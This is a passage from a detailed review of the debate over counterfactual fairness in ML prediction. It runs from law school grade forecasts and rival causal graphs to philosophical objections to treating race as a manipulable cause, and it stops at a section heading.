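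To show that this goal can conflict with counterfactual fairness, they imagine two people, exactly one of whom is charming, with each equally likely to be that person. A predictor favours the charming person if both are short and the other person if both are tall. Each has an even chance of a good forecast at either height, so the predictor is counterfactually fair, but changing their height reverses their order. The example depends on a link between the two people's traits, whereas the definition of counterfactual fairness considers one person at a time. The example therefore has little bearing on a law school that calculates each applicant's forecast separately.

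### Six methods on the law school data

Rosenblatt and Witter compared six methods of predicting first-year grades. Three are named after Kusner and colleagues' levels, two are the rescaling rules, and the last is a full linear model that uses LSAT, UGPA, race and sex without correction. They treated race as binary, so race and sex together define four groups.

The relaxed definition of counterfactual fairness in *When Worlds Collide* is based on how likely a person's prediction is to change by more than a set amount when the protected attribute changes. When tested against this definition, the Level 2 and Level 3 models pass perfectly by construction because they predict from latent variables alone, so the result is not evidence that the latent variables are right.

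The test for demographic parity was the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all students by predicted outcome and compares the average rank in each group. A large H statistic means the groups' average ranks differ. The p-value is the probability of an H at least that large if the groups had the same distribution of predictions.

| Method | RMSE | H for the forecasts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full linear model | 0.881 | 829 | 2.53 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
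| "Level 1" (LSAT and UGPA only) | 0.933 | 221 | 9.81 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.346 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | 69.3 | 5.97 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rescaling by mean and spread | 0.919 | 0.165 | 0.983 |
| Rescaling by percentile | 0.921 | 0.035 | 0.998 |

The comparison between Level 2 and the two rescaling rules is the most favourable to Rosenblatt and Witter. Level 2 and both rules pass the parity test, and the rules' errors are about 2 per cent lower than Level 2's. Their broader claim that the rules are more accurate than all three existing methods is inconsistent with their own figures, because Level 3 has a lower error than either rule.

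Level 3, however, fails the parity test. The test also found group differences in Level 3's latent variables, with an H of 10.8 for the UGPA residuals (p = 0.0126) and 84.6 for the LSAT residuals (p = 3.21 × 10⁻¹⁸). Subtracting group averages makes the averages equal but leaves any differences in the shape of the distributions, and a test on thousands of students can detect small ones. The failure is evidence against the Level 3 equations, which assume that the residuals have the same distribution in every group, but not against the definition of counterfactual fairness.

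Rosenblatt and Witter also claim that the rescaling rules are more efficient, but they publish no running times. The claim is plausible for Level 2, which took a long time to sample in the replication of Kusner and colleagues' experiment, but less obvious for Level 3, which needs only a few linear regressions. They repeated the comparison on loan records and artificial health data and report that the results agreed.

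Their last test compared rankings within a group. They plotted the rank of each of 40 randomly chosen Black men under all six methods. The full model and the two rescaling rules necessarily gave the same order, while the three levels changed that order substantially.

This result is suspect for Level 3. If every step is an ordinary least-squares regression and race and sex enter each one in the same way, then by the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem the Level 3 predictor gives LSAT and UGPA exactly the same weights as the full predictor. The two predictions then differ only by a constant for each combination of race and sex, so students within each such group must keep the same order. The shuffling probably comes from how the models were fitted. The "Level 1" error also suggests this, because it is 0.933, whereas Kusner and colleagues got 0.894 from a regression on the same two scores and the replication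 got 0.896.

The algebra undermines the ordering experiment but strengthens the main argument. Level 3 is the full predictor with its race and sex components removed, which is almost the same as the rescaling rule without the adjustment for spread. On this task, the most accurate causal predictor does what Rosenblatt and Witter say a school could do without a causal model.

### Silva's reply

Ricardo Silva is one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts Theorem 5 for a special class of models and rejects Theorem 4.

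The special class contains models whose forecasts depend only on background terms not associated with the protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness also permits other forecasts, such as those based on a parent's race, which would differ between groups and so violate demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues had a rule that the causes of race should be protected as well. Silva now says this was advice about choosing protected attributes and never part of the definition, and admits that the original wording was confusing. Theorem 5 also does not cover path-dependent versions of the definition.

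The objection to Theorem 4 is deeper. It concerns two scores for the same student: the one the student would get as a Black person and the one the student would get as a white person. Silva supposes that the two are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and that a correlation, ρ, describes how closely they go together. For a Black student who scored x, the expected score as a white student is

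μ₁ + ρσ₁(x − μ₀)/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation for Black students and μ₁ and σ₁ are those for white students. Records can supply all four of these numbers, provided that nothing else links race to the scores. They cannot supply ρ, because each student has only one of the two scores.

The Black student in the earlier example, with an LSAT score of 35, is 0.97 standard deviations above the Black average, using Wightman's means and standard deviations for bar examinees. A school that bases its forecasts on scores standardised within each racial group satisfies demographic parity, at least if scores in both groups are normally distributed. The forecast for this student is counterfactually fair only if the student, had they been white, would also have been 0.97 standard deviations above the white average.

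| Correlation between the two scores | Expected LSAT score as white | Standard deviation around it | Expected standardised score as white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.22 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 39.86 | 4.23 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 37.50 | 4.89 | 0 |
| −1 | 32.78 | 0 | −0.97 |

Only a correlation of 1 makes the forecast fair. At 1, whatever lifted this student above other Black students would have lifted the student equally far above other white students, had the student been white. At 0.5, some of that advantage would not have carried over. For example, the student may have been unusually good at coping with a badly funded school, which would have mattered less elsewhere. A correlation of −1 corresponds to the earlier invented equation in which diligence lowers scores in one group. The recorded scores are the same in all four cases.

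Experiments could not reveal the correlation either, and Kusner and colleagues had conceded that this was true of structural equations in general. Silva concludes that any claim to replace counterfactual fairness with a purely statistical standard must contain a causal assumption. In the proof of Theorem 4, that assumption enters when the forecast is labelled a "latent variable". A latent variable in a structural causal model is supposed to help produce the person's scores, but the proof does not show that the forecast does.

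Silva concedes that demographic parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions. In one such case, everything is normally distributed, and a score is the sum of a group effect and a single error term that stays the same whichever group the person belongs to. A linear forecast from the score and the group then satisfies demographic parity only if it depends on that error term alone, which makes it counterfactually fair. The Level 3 model has this additive form, so the concession covers one of the two law school models in dispute, although Silva presents such cases as of little interest.

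#### The complaints about the experiment

Silva also objects to the method that the experiment calls Level 1. The dataset has no variables that a true Level 1 predictor could use. Rosenblatt and Witter reasoned that suitable variables hardly ever exist in practice, so they used LSAT and UGPA without race or sex instead. This is the unaware predictor, which counterfactual fairness was meant to improve on. The objection is correct, so one of the "three existing algorithms" in the comparison is not a counterfactual fairness method. The unaware predictor's H statistic of 221 is evidence for Kusner and colleagues' view that leaving out race is not enough.

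Silva asks why a fair forecast should keep students within a group in the order given by one particular unfair forecast. To test this, Silva fitted the full regression to half the law school data and drew samples of 40 Black students from the other half. Silva ranked each sample twice, once by the students' real first-year grades and once by the regression's forecasts, both adjusted by the percentile rule. The two rankings agreed only weakly because LSAT and UGPA predict first-year grades poorly, so a school that preserves the regression's order also preserves a good deal of error.

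Silva adds that the three levels were bound to produce different orders because each uses different information. This reasonably explains the order under Level 2, which weights the scores by how well they indicate knowledge. It doesn't explain the changes in order under Level 3, because the regression algebra means that Level 3 must give the same order as the full model.

### When the two standards coincide

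Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity only in some settings, which Anthis and Veitch (2023) identify in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. They divide a person's record into the part that the protected attribute affects and the part that it does not. The equivalence holds if and only if the unaffected part has no open path to the attribute in the causal graph and is therefore statistically independent of it.

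Under other causal graphs, counterfactual fairness corresponds to other group standards. Equalised odds requires people with the same actual outcome to have the same chance of a favourable forecast, whatever their group. Calibration requires people with the same forecast to have the same chance of a good outcome, whatever their group. The table gives the three cases that Anthis and Veitch work through, with a law school version of each.

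| Source of the link between group and outcome | Law school version | Equivalent group standard |
|---|---|---|
| Error in measuring the outcome | Race affects the recorded grade but not the real performance | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Race and first-year grades both affect who stays in the data | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the predictors | Race and entry scores both affect who enters the data | Calibration |

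Kusner and colleagues' models resemble the measurement case. But the dataset includes only students who had already been admitted to law school, and Fawkes and colleagues argue that this kind of selection undermines such models. If the link between race and grades came only from selection on the predictors, a school should check that its forecasts are calibrated rather than equalise them across groups.

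Anthis and Veitch confirmed the mathematical results on US census records, to which they added an artificial protected attribute and biases designed to fit the mathematics. The counterfactually fair predictor's demographic parity gap was −0.0005 under measurement error, but 0.13 and 0.14 under the two kinds of selection.

The equivalences also assume faithfulness, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly. The rescaling rules violate this assumption by design, because they use race to cancel the effect of race on the scores. The result therefore does not show that Theorem 4 holds for the forecasts Rosenblatt and Witter have in mind.

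The Berkeley admissions data illustrate what the basic definition misses when it coincides with demographic parity. In 1973 Berkeley's graduate division admitted about 44.2 per cent of male applicants and 34.6 per cent of female applicants, although rates within departments did not differ significantly by sex. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, prove that Kusner and colleagues' basic definition implies demographic parity in this case. The proof averages over departments much as Theorem 5 averages over records. It holds even if a hidden trait, such as technical skill, affects both an applicant's choice of department and the decision, provided nothing hidden also affects sex.

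Admissions at Berkeley fail both the basic definition and demographic parity because the overall admission rates for men and women differed. But the case is famous because the overall rates seem to be the wrong comparison. The path-dependent version permits sex to affect admission through choice of department. Bhadane and colleagues show that, if no hidden trait is involved, testing this version amounts to testing whether admission is independent of sex within each department.

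If a hidden trait is possible, only a weaker test is available. For each department, the test adds the share of all women who applied there and were admitted to the share of all men who applied there and were rejected. If this sum exceeds 1, or does so with the sexes swapped, the assumed graph implies direct discrimination. That can happen only if a department attracts a very large share of all applicants. The data for the six largest departments passed the test easily, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness is undecidable from these records because both fair and unfair processes could have produced them.

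A causal model therefore adds most when someone wants to treat some effects of an attribute as acceptable. Kusner and colleagues accept no such effects in the law school experiment, which brings their method as close to demographic parity as it can get.

### Mathematics and the meaning of a causal model

Much of the dispute is settled. A counterfactually fair forecast satisfies demographic parity if it depends only on latent variables that are independent of the protected attribute. Rosenblatt and Witter prove this result, Silva accepts it, and it applies to both law school models as written. A forecast can also satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair under a given causal model, as in the examples of the lottery and the student with an uncertain counterfactual score.

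The remaining dispute is whether the latent variable in Theorem 4 belongs to a causal model at all, and Silva has the stronger argument. The proof's algebra is correct if a modeller may choose the latent variable after seeing the forecast and need not explain how that variable produced the student's scores. But almost any forecast that met demographic parity would then be counterfactually fair, and the word "counterfactual" would no longer refer to what would have happened to anyone. Rosenblatt and Witter's own definition of counterfactual fairness begins with a given causal model, so the model should come first.

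That result is less useful to a law school than it sounds. A school that accepts the Level 3 equations will calculate nearly the same predictions as one that simply subtracts group averages without using them. If a school doubts the equations' justification for subtracting the averages, it will need to find another, because the calculation doesn't provide one.

Equalising predictions may also fail to give a school what it wants. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan and colleagues examine several causal definitions of fairness, with college admissions as their running example. Enforcing these definitions can produce a student body that is both less academically prepared and less diverse than other natural policies would produce. They suggest that a college that values diversity could give it explicit weight in its admissions objective instead of restricting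 which policies are allowed.

Silva answers this kind of worry by saying that counterfactual fairness governs what information a forecast may use and leaves the admission decision open. A school can combine the forecast with other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from particular backgrounds. Silva also grants that a fair forecast does not make law school any easier for students who still face the disadvantages that lowered their entry scores. Silva suggests that institutions share the risk, for example by making it easy to transfer to a more suitable programme.

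## The case that race cannot be switched like a variable

Silva's reply to Rosenblatt and Witter assumes that there is a fact about how a Black student would have scored as a white student, even though no record or experiment could reveal it. Several philosophers and social scientists doubt that there is any such fact. They object to the arrow from race to LSAT, which appears in both of Kusner and colleagues' models. In their view, unequal schooling and treatment are part of what race is, so race cannot be a separate cause of them.

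### Race as a trait and race as a social position

Statisticians have argued for decades over whether race can be a cause. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and no experimenter can change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks the real difficulty, which this debate misses, is saying what the imagined change of race would consist of. People can reason about a cause even when practical obstacles prevent them from manipulating it.

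Kohler-Hausmann, a sociologist and professor of law, criticises the test for discrimination that compares two people who are identical except for race. The test makes sense if race is only a set of signs, such as skin colour or a distinctive name, because two people can easily differ in those and in nothing else. But if race were only that, refusing to hire someone over skin colour would be like refusing someone over freckles, which is irrational and unkind but hardly a reason for constitutional amendments. Most academics accept the constructivist view that slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories and that institutions still maintain them. On this view, race is a social position that affects where people live, which schools they attend and what others make of their qualifications, so nobody can change it while holding all of those fixed.

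Kohler-Hausmann compares trying to measure the effect of race alone to measuring how being Germany instead of Uruguay affects a country. A researcher who removes history, language and institutions to isolate that effect has nothing left to measure.

Kohler-Hausmann makes clear that the argument has force only for those who accept the constructivist view. Kohler-Hausmann's further claim, that anyone who rejects this view cannot explain why discrimination is a distinctive wrong, is less convincing. A person could define race simply as ancestry, without making history part of the definition, and still think it especially wrong to act on race because of the harm that people with that ancestry have suffered.

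### Parts and effects

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) develop the argument into an objection to causal graphs. To compute a counterfactual, a modeller changes the equation for race and leaves every other equation alone. This is legitimate only if the model is modular, meaning that a change to one mechanism doesn't disturb the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of religion to explain why they think social categories are not modular.

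Attending Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this relation constitutive, because the part exists together with the whole instead of coming after it as an effect would. Sending all Catholics to a Saturday service at a temple instead would therefore produce a different religion with unknown effects. But if a modeller draws an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Mass and assumes the graph is modular, they can make this change while keeping Catholicism's present meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare the mistake to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and asking how the water now behaves, even though only a hydroxide ion remains.

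Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is sex and admission to Berkeley's graduate departments. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and they regard this pattern as part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. An arrow from sex to choice of department implies that the pattern could disappear while sex kept its meaning and its other effects. By the same reasoning, if inferior schooling is part of what it is to be Black in the United States, then an arrow in the law school graph that represents the effect of race on the LSAT through schooling treats a part of race as a consequence of race.

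The reasoning is more plausible for schooling than for the score itself, since a Black student who scores 45 on the LSAT is no less Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann anticipate this point, noting that Mass helps define Catholicism as a social category even though some Catholics never attend. But counterfactual fairness concerns one applicant at a time, and imagining a single student as white doesn't change the social meaning of race, just as one person's conversion doesn't change Catholicism. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that causal models describe general dependencies and that individuals matter only as evidence for them. That is true of the law school models, which calculate each student's counterfactual score from the gap between whole groups, but it does not show that every question about one student is incoherent.

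Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, draw on theories of what makes a counterfactual statement true. They review work in philosophy and social science and conclude that fairness methods based on counterfactuals can require an incoherent theory of social categories. They suggest that, most often, these categories may not allow the imagined change, in which case nothing determines whether the counterfactual statement is true or false. For the student with an LSAT score of 35, this would mean that the estimate "43 had the student been white" has no correct value to be compared with. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend caution, which is milder than Kohler-Hausmann's conclusion that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong.

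### Jamal and the three Gregs

Lily Hu's essay *Disparate Causes, pt. II*, published by Phenomenal World in 2019, includes an example about a Black school student named Jamal. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a 2023 post by Jessica on a statistics blog at Columbia University, quotes the example to show how hard causal questions about race become in practice. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had used the names Greg and Jamal in a 2004 experiment, in which they sent employers identical résumés under names typical of white or Black Americans.

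Jamal has a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona High School, which Hu describes as predominantly Black, and is applying for a job. To find out whether the employer treated Jamal fairly, a causal method compares Jamal with a white counterpart, Greg. Hu offers three possible versions of Greg.

| Counterpart | High school | Grade average | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Pomona | 3.7 | Identical to Jamal's |
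| Greg1 | Pomona | 3.9 | Racial gap in grades at Pomona |
| Greg2 | Diamond Ranch, described as predominantly white | 3.82 | National racial gap in grades |

Hu argues that the facts cannot settle which Greg to compare with Jamal. The gap at Pomona and the national gap are equally real, and a researcher could also use the gap for the state or for students in Jamal's year. Picking a Greg means deciding which of Jamal's disadvantages the employer should make up for, which is already a judgement about fairness. A commenter on the Columbia blog pointed out that Pomona is mostly Hispanic and under 7 per cent Black, and that Diamond Ranch is about 4 per cent white, but the argument doesn't depend on these details.

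Hu concludes more broadly that people will say a causal method identified the unfair effects correctly if its results match what they already consider fair, and will otherwise redraw the graph until they do. Hu therefore doubts that the causal reasoning contributes anything of its own. This view underrates the value of having to be consistent. A school that defends one graph for Black applicants has to accept what the same graph implies for Hispanic applicants, which may surprise it.

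Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) quotes Kohler-Hausmann's description of an ideal experiment and presents it as a way forward, but Kohler-Hausmann describes the experiment in order to reject it. In this experiment, the researcher removes the average differences in qualifications that racial institutions have produced. Once everything those institutions produced is gone, only skin colour and similar signs remain, and race in the constructivist sense has disappeared. The experiment closely resembles the Level 3 model's subtraction of group averages.

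### Which white law student?

The Black law student from the earlier example (LSAT score 35, UGPA 3.20) has at least as many possible counterparts as Jamal. The figures below again use Wightman's averages and standard deviations for bar examinees.

| White counterpart | LSAT | UGPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same record, with only the race on the application changed | 35 | 3.20 |
| Same college, adjusted for the racial gaps among its students | Unknown | Unknown |
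| Adjusted for the average gaps among all examinees | 43.11 | 3.56 |
| Same number of standard deviations above the group average | 42.22 | 3.54 |

The Level 3 equations produce the counterpart with a score of 43.11. A school that prefers a counterpart from the same college cannot calculate one, because the columns Kusner and colleagues used do not record where students went to college. The columns also omit family income, so the school cannot look for a white student whose family has a similar income.

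Whether a forecast counts as fair depends on which counterpart the student is compared with. An unaware predictor, which leaves out race, is fair if the counterpart has the same record, because both get the same forecast, but unfair if the counterpart has a score of 43.11, because that counterpart gets a higher forecast. Kusner and colleagues' finding that leaving out race does not make a forecast fair therefore relies on comparing the student with somebody who has a different record.

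Part of the disagreement is about when the imagined change in race happens. Aida Rahmattalabi and Alice Xiang examine how the nature and timing of a change in race or sex affect a causal analysis of fairness. If the student's race changes when an admissions officer opens the file, the scores stay as they are. If it changes at birth, everything up to the admission test may differ, including the student's family, and it is unclear what makes the white counterpart the same person. In Kusner and colleagues' models, the two are the same person because they share the same background terms. This definition is precise, but it equates a person with whatever is left of the scores after the model has removed the effects of race and sex.

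Kohler-Hausmann describes a similar problem for a researcher who wants to show an employer two equally educated applicants, one Black and one white. Giving each a high school diploma is not enough, since schools in Black neighbourhoods are on average worse and the employer may know it. If the Black applicant attended a well-known white school, the employer may suspect that affirmative action played a part. Adding a test score doesn't solve the problem, because tests measure abilities that develop in unequal surroundings. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that a researcher can make a reasonable choice, but says it can be defended only with arguments about society and fairness.

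### Replies from defenders of causal models

Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions. In the law school case, these might include changing the schools a student attended or the expectations of the student's teachers. These changes are easier to imagine than a change of race, so the reply makes the arrow from race to LSAT easier to interpret. But the Level 3 model represents them all with one number, the gap of about eight points between Black and white students, and nothing in the data shows which interventions that number covers.

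Kohler-Hausmann discusses a similar proposal by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that researchers can study separately. But the effect of one stick may depend on the others. A change in neighbourhood, for example, may do less for a Black family than for a white one if the new neighbours and teachers treat the family differently. Adding up the effects of single changes would then give the wrong total for a change of race.

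Clark Glymour, a philosopher, and Madelyn Glymour replied to sceptics in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann place them among the writers who deny that human inability to manipulate something is a principled reason to reject it as a cause. The point is sound, since the Moon's gravity causes tides even though nobody can move the Moon. However, it works better against Holland and Rubin's slogan than against the constructivists, because a physicist can say exactly what moving the Moon would involve, while it is harder to say what making a law student white would involve. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that practical limits do not rule out a cause, and even cites the Glymours in support.

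Audit experiments avoid the difficulty by changing only what a decision-maker perceives. In James Greiner and Donald Rubin's formal account, the subject of the experiment is the employer, and the treatment is the applicant's race as the employer perceives it. A researcher can vary that perception at a definite moment by changing the name on a résumé, without having to imagine how the applicant's life would have gone if they were of another race. If employers call Greg more often than Jamal when the two résumés are otherwise identical, the names caused the difference, whatever the correct theory of race is.

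Kohler-Hausmann accepts audit experiments as evidence of discrimination but disputes the usual explanation of why they are evidence. A diploma or a previous job can mean something different on a Black applicant's résumé, so the employer does not see two identical people with different labels. Hu adds that nobody runs audits with the names Katie and Claire, though employers might well prefer one to the other. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because they already know what those names mean socially. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann examine the assumptions behind equating the effect of perceived race with discrimination, since studies of that effect could help establish or discredit claims in court.

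The audit reply preserves a causal question about the law school forecast, but not the one Kusner and colleagues ask. An audit of a law school would send its admissions office files that are identical except for the applicant's name. That could reveal prejudice among the staff, but a formula that never receives the name or race would pass automatically. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach depends on not holding the decision-maker responsible for earlier events, which are the events Kusner and colleagues want to correct for.

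In 2025, philosophers proposed a more direct answer, based on causal abstraction. An abstraction is a simple causal model whose variables summarise those of a more detailed one. Temperature, for instance, summarises the motion of many molecules, and heating a gas means changing those motions together. Race can likewise summarise a set of more detailed social facts. Changing a person's race in the simple model means changing the corresponding facts together in the detailed one. The facts that make up race no longer have to stay fixed while race changes, so the objection about modularity is much weaker.

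The modeller still has to decide which facts race summarises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poor schooling lowers a Black student's LSAT score by five points and that teachers' low expectations lower it by three. If race includes both, changing it raises a score of 35 to 43. If race includes only the expectations, and the modeller holds schooling fixed as a separate circumstance, the score rises to 38. This reply is stronger than the others because it preserves the constructivists' distinction between parts and effects and still produces definite counterfactuals. It also requires the modeller to state a view of race, which critics can then dispute. But a law school could not use it on these data, which have no columns for any of the parts.

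### Keeping race fixed and changing the circumstances

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, try to reason about counterfactuals without changing race. Joshua Loftus is one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness. Here he and his colleagues ask what would have to be different for a Black applicant, who remains Black, to receive another forecast, rather than what forecast that applicant would have received as a white applicant. This is a backtracking counterfactual, which explains a different outcome by different starting conditions and leaves every equation in the model unchanged.

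Their simplest illustration is an employer who hires anyone from the majority group and anyone who has the right qualifications. A minority applicant can get the job only by being qualified, while a majority applicant can get it either way. Comparing these routes reveals the unfairness without imagining any applicant as a member of the other group.

For the experiments, Bynum and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation.

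1. Infer each person's background terms from the record, and divide them into those the person could change and those the person could not. Race stays fixed.
2. Draw new values for the changeable terms from their distribution in the whole population.
3. Recompute the scores and the forecast with the original equations.
4. Collect the draws that lead to a particular forecast and examine the circumstances in them.

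The researcher also chooses an opportunity set, S, which contains the changeable things that represent a person's opportunity. A predictor gives a person equal opportunity if

P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*)

for every possible forecast y\*. The asterisks mark counterfactual values. In words, the circumstances that would lead this person to a given forecast must have the same distribution as those that would lead people in general to it. On the law school data, Bynum and colleagues compared each student with the racial groups instead of with the whole population.

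They took a random sample of 5,000 students and reduced race to majority or minority and first-year grades to high or low. LSAT and UGPA follow the Level 3 equations, with U_L and U_G as their error terms. They tested a random predictor and versions of three predictors from Kusner and colleagues' experiment: the full, the unaware and the counterfactually fair Level 3 predictor. They tested each with two opportunity sets, one containing U_L and U_G and the other adding the LSAT score.

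Bynum and colleagues measured the distance between two probability distributions using a version of the maximum mean discrepancy based on the energy distance. It compares the typical gap between a draw from one distribution and a draw from the other with the typical gap between two draws from the same distribution. A predictor meets the standard if the distance is zero for every student. They published the distances as plots and reported that no predictor met the standard when the opportunity set included the LSAT score.

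This result follows from the equations. Suppose an unaware predictor forecasts high grades for anyone who scores at least 37 on the LSAT. With Wightman's group averages, a Black student needs an error term of at least 7.61 to reach that score, while a white student needs at least −0.50. The two students get the same forecast under different circumstances, so the predictor fails even with the narrower opportunity set. The full predictor fails for a similar reason. Under the counterfactually fair predictor, both students need the same error terms, and under the random predictor, neither needs any particular error term, so in theory both predictors pass.

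Adding the LSAT score to the set changes this for every predictor. Race remains fixed, so the redrawn scores of Black students still centre on about 29 and those of white students on about 37. The two distributions differ even when the forecast is random. Bynum and colleagues found the same in an artificial hiring dataset where one qualification was unequal between age groups. They concluded that only changing the process that produced the inequality could make the outcome fair. The law school result therefore comes largely from the chosen set and would recur in any data with a similar gap in scores.

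The new approach answers the narrow form of the objection because it does not require anyone to imagine a Black student as white. Bynum and colleagues also treat a social category as a grouping of people who need not share any trait, and a constructivist can accept that much.

But each error term is still calculated by subtracting the average for the student's race and sex from the student's score. If those averages are effects of race, the model again contains the disputed arrow. If they only describe the groups, the school needs another reason to treat a student's distance from the group average as changeable and the average as fixed. A Black student who studies harder for the test is trying to raise the whole score and cannot know which part of it the model will count as personal.

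The approach therefore moves the hardest judgement from choosing a white counterpart to choosing an opportunity set. Bynum and colleagues acknowledge that people must decide which inequalities are morally acceptable before they can call a predictor fair. The counterfactually fair predictor should pass when the opportunity set excludes the LSAT score, but it fails when the score is included. Choosing between the two sets means deciding whether unequal test scores are themselves unequal opportunities. Similarly, choosing between the Gregs means deciding which of Jamal's disadvantages an employer should consider.

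## Which arrows belong in the causal graph

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2024) wrote that researchers in causal fairness widely agree on the causal graph for the Law School data. In a longer paper, also called *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) used a graph with two arrows that Kusner and colleagues had left out, from UGPA to LSAT and from LSAT to FYA. They argued that the order of events makes both arrows plausible. They also thought the new graph was more realistic because it lets race and sex affect first-year grades indirectly as well as directly.

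### Six graphs for the same few columns

Other papers have drawn the graph differently. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) assumed that UGPA affects LSAT, and noted that this departs from Kusner and colleagues. Two other papers used algorithms to choose some of the arrows. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* used LiNGAM, a method that infers the direction of arrows from the shape of the data. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables help predict which others.

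| Graph | Arrows among the scores and the outcome | Hidden causes | Origin of the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues, Level 2 | None | Knowledge, which affects UGPA, LSAT and FYA | Judgement |
| Kusner and colleagues, Level 3 | None | Error terms that may be correlated | Judgement |
| Fernandes Machado and colleagues | UGPA → LSAT, with first-year grades last | None | Judgement |
| Robertson and colleagues, 2025 | UGPA → LSAT and LSAT → FYA | None | Judgement, from the order of events |
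| *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* | Chosen by LiNGAM, with FYA last | None | 21,791 records, with race and sex fixed as starting points |
| *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* | LSAT → bar passage and UGPA → bar passage | None | 20,798 records, with bar passage fixed as the end point |

The survey's network is the weakest guide to causes because its arrows represent statistical dependence. The survey also splits every score into two ranges before fitting the network, for example at 37 on the LSAT and 3.3 on UGPA. It reports that bar passage depends on LSAT, UGPA and race, but does not mention law school grades, which Wightman had found to be the best predictor. The coarse splits may explain this omission.

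### Can a test score cause a grade?

An arrow from LSAT to FYA means that raising an applicant's test score, while changing nothing else about the applicant, would change their first-year grades. The score itself could have this effect. A higher score can win a scholarship, which leaves more time for study, or it can raise a student's confidence. It can also get the student into a more selective school, which might lower FYA because the Council standardised it within each school, but the usual extract does not record which school a student attended.

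Most people who believe the LSAT matters for grades think that the test measures careful reading and reasoning, and that these skills help in law school. In that case the skills cause both the score and the grades, and the graph should look like Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model, with no arrow from LSAT to FYA.

The arrow from UGPA to LSAT raises the same difficulty. What a student learned while earning the grades might affect the test score, but the grades themselves do not. The order of events can rule out an arrow that runs backwards in time, but it cannot show that a forward arrow exists. The order is also not strict, since UGPA averages several years of work and many applicants take the test before their last college grades are in.

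Researchers cannot tell from the records whether a score causes grades or only measures something that does. In an invented example, the correlations among students of the same race and sex are 0.4 between LSAT and FYA, 0.3 between UGPA and FYA, and 0.2 between UGPA and LSAT. Two quite different models reproduce these numbers exactly.

| | Model with hidden knowledge | Model with arrows between scores |
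|---|---|---|
| Weights | Knowledge → UGPA 0.39, → LSAT 0.52, → FYA 0.77 | UGPA → LSAT 0.20, UGPA → FYA 0.23, LSAT → FYA 0.35 |
| Effect on FYA of raising only the LSAT by one standard deviation | None | 0.35 standard deviations |

In the first model, the correlation between two scores is the product of their weights, so LSAT and FYA have a correlation of 0.52 × 0.77, or 0.40. Three weights are enough to match almost any three positive correlations, so a good fit is no evidence that a single trait called knowledge exists. An experiment could distinguish the two models by giving some applicants coaching that raised their scores without improving their reasoning, but nobody ran one on the 1991 class.

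### How an added arrow divides the effect of race

Adding an arrow from LSAT to FYA makes indirect some of the effect of race that Kusner and colleagues' graph treats as direct. In Wightman's table of bar examinees, the final law grades of white and Black students differ by 1.14 standard deviations. This example uses that difference as a stand-in for the gap in FYA and assumes, with invented numbers, that each LSAT point raises FYA by 0.05 and each point of UGPA raises the LSAT by 5.

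| Path from race to FYA | Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 graph | Graph with both added arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Race → FYA | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Race → LSAT → FYA | 0 | 0.32 |
| Race → UGPA → LSAT → FYA | 0 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The total gap is the same in both graphs, but how it divides into direct and indirect effects can matter in law. Robertson and colleagues draw on a framework by Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim that likens direct effects to disparate treatment and indirect effects to disparate impact, the legal term for neutral rules that burden one group more. Someone could describe the whole gap as direct using the first graph, but in the second, more than a third of it passes through a test that a school might defend as relevant to legal study.

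"Direct" here only means that the effect does not pass through any recorded column. If the table had a column for financial aid, some of the 0.73 might count as an indirect effect through aid. The direct effect of race on FYA is therefore poor evidence of how law schools treated their students, whichever graph a researcher uses.

### When the choice makes little difference

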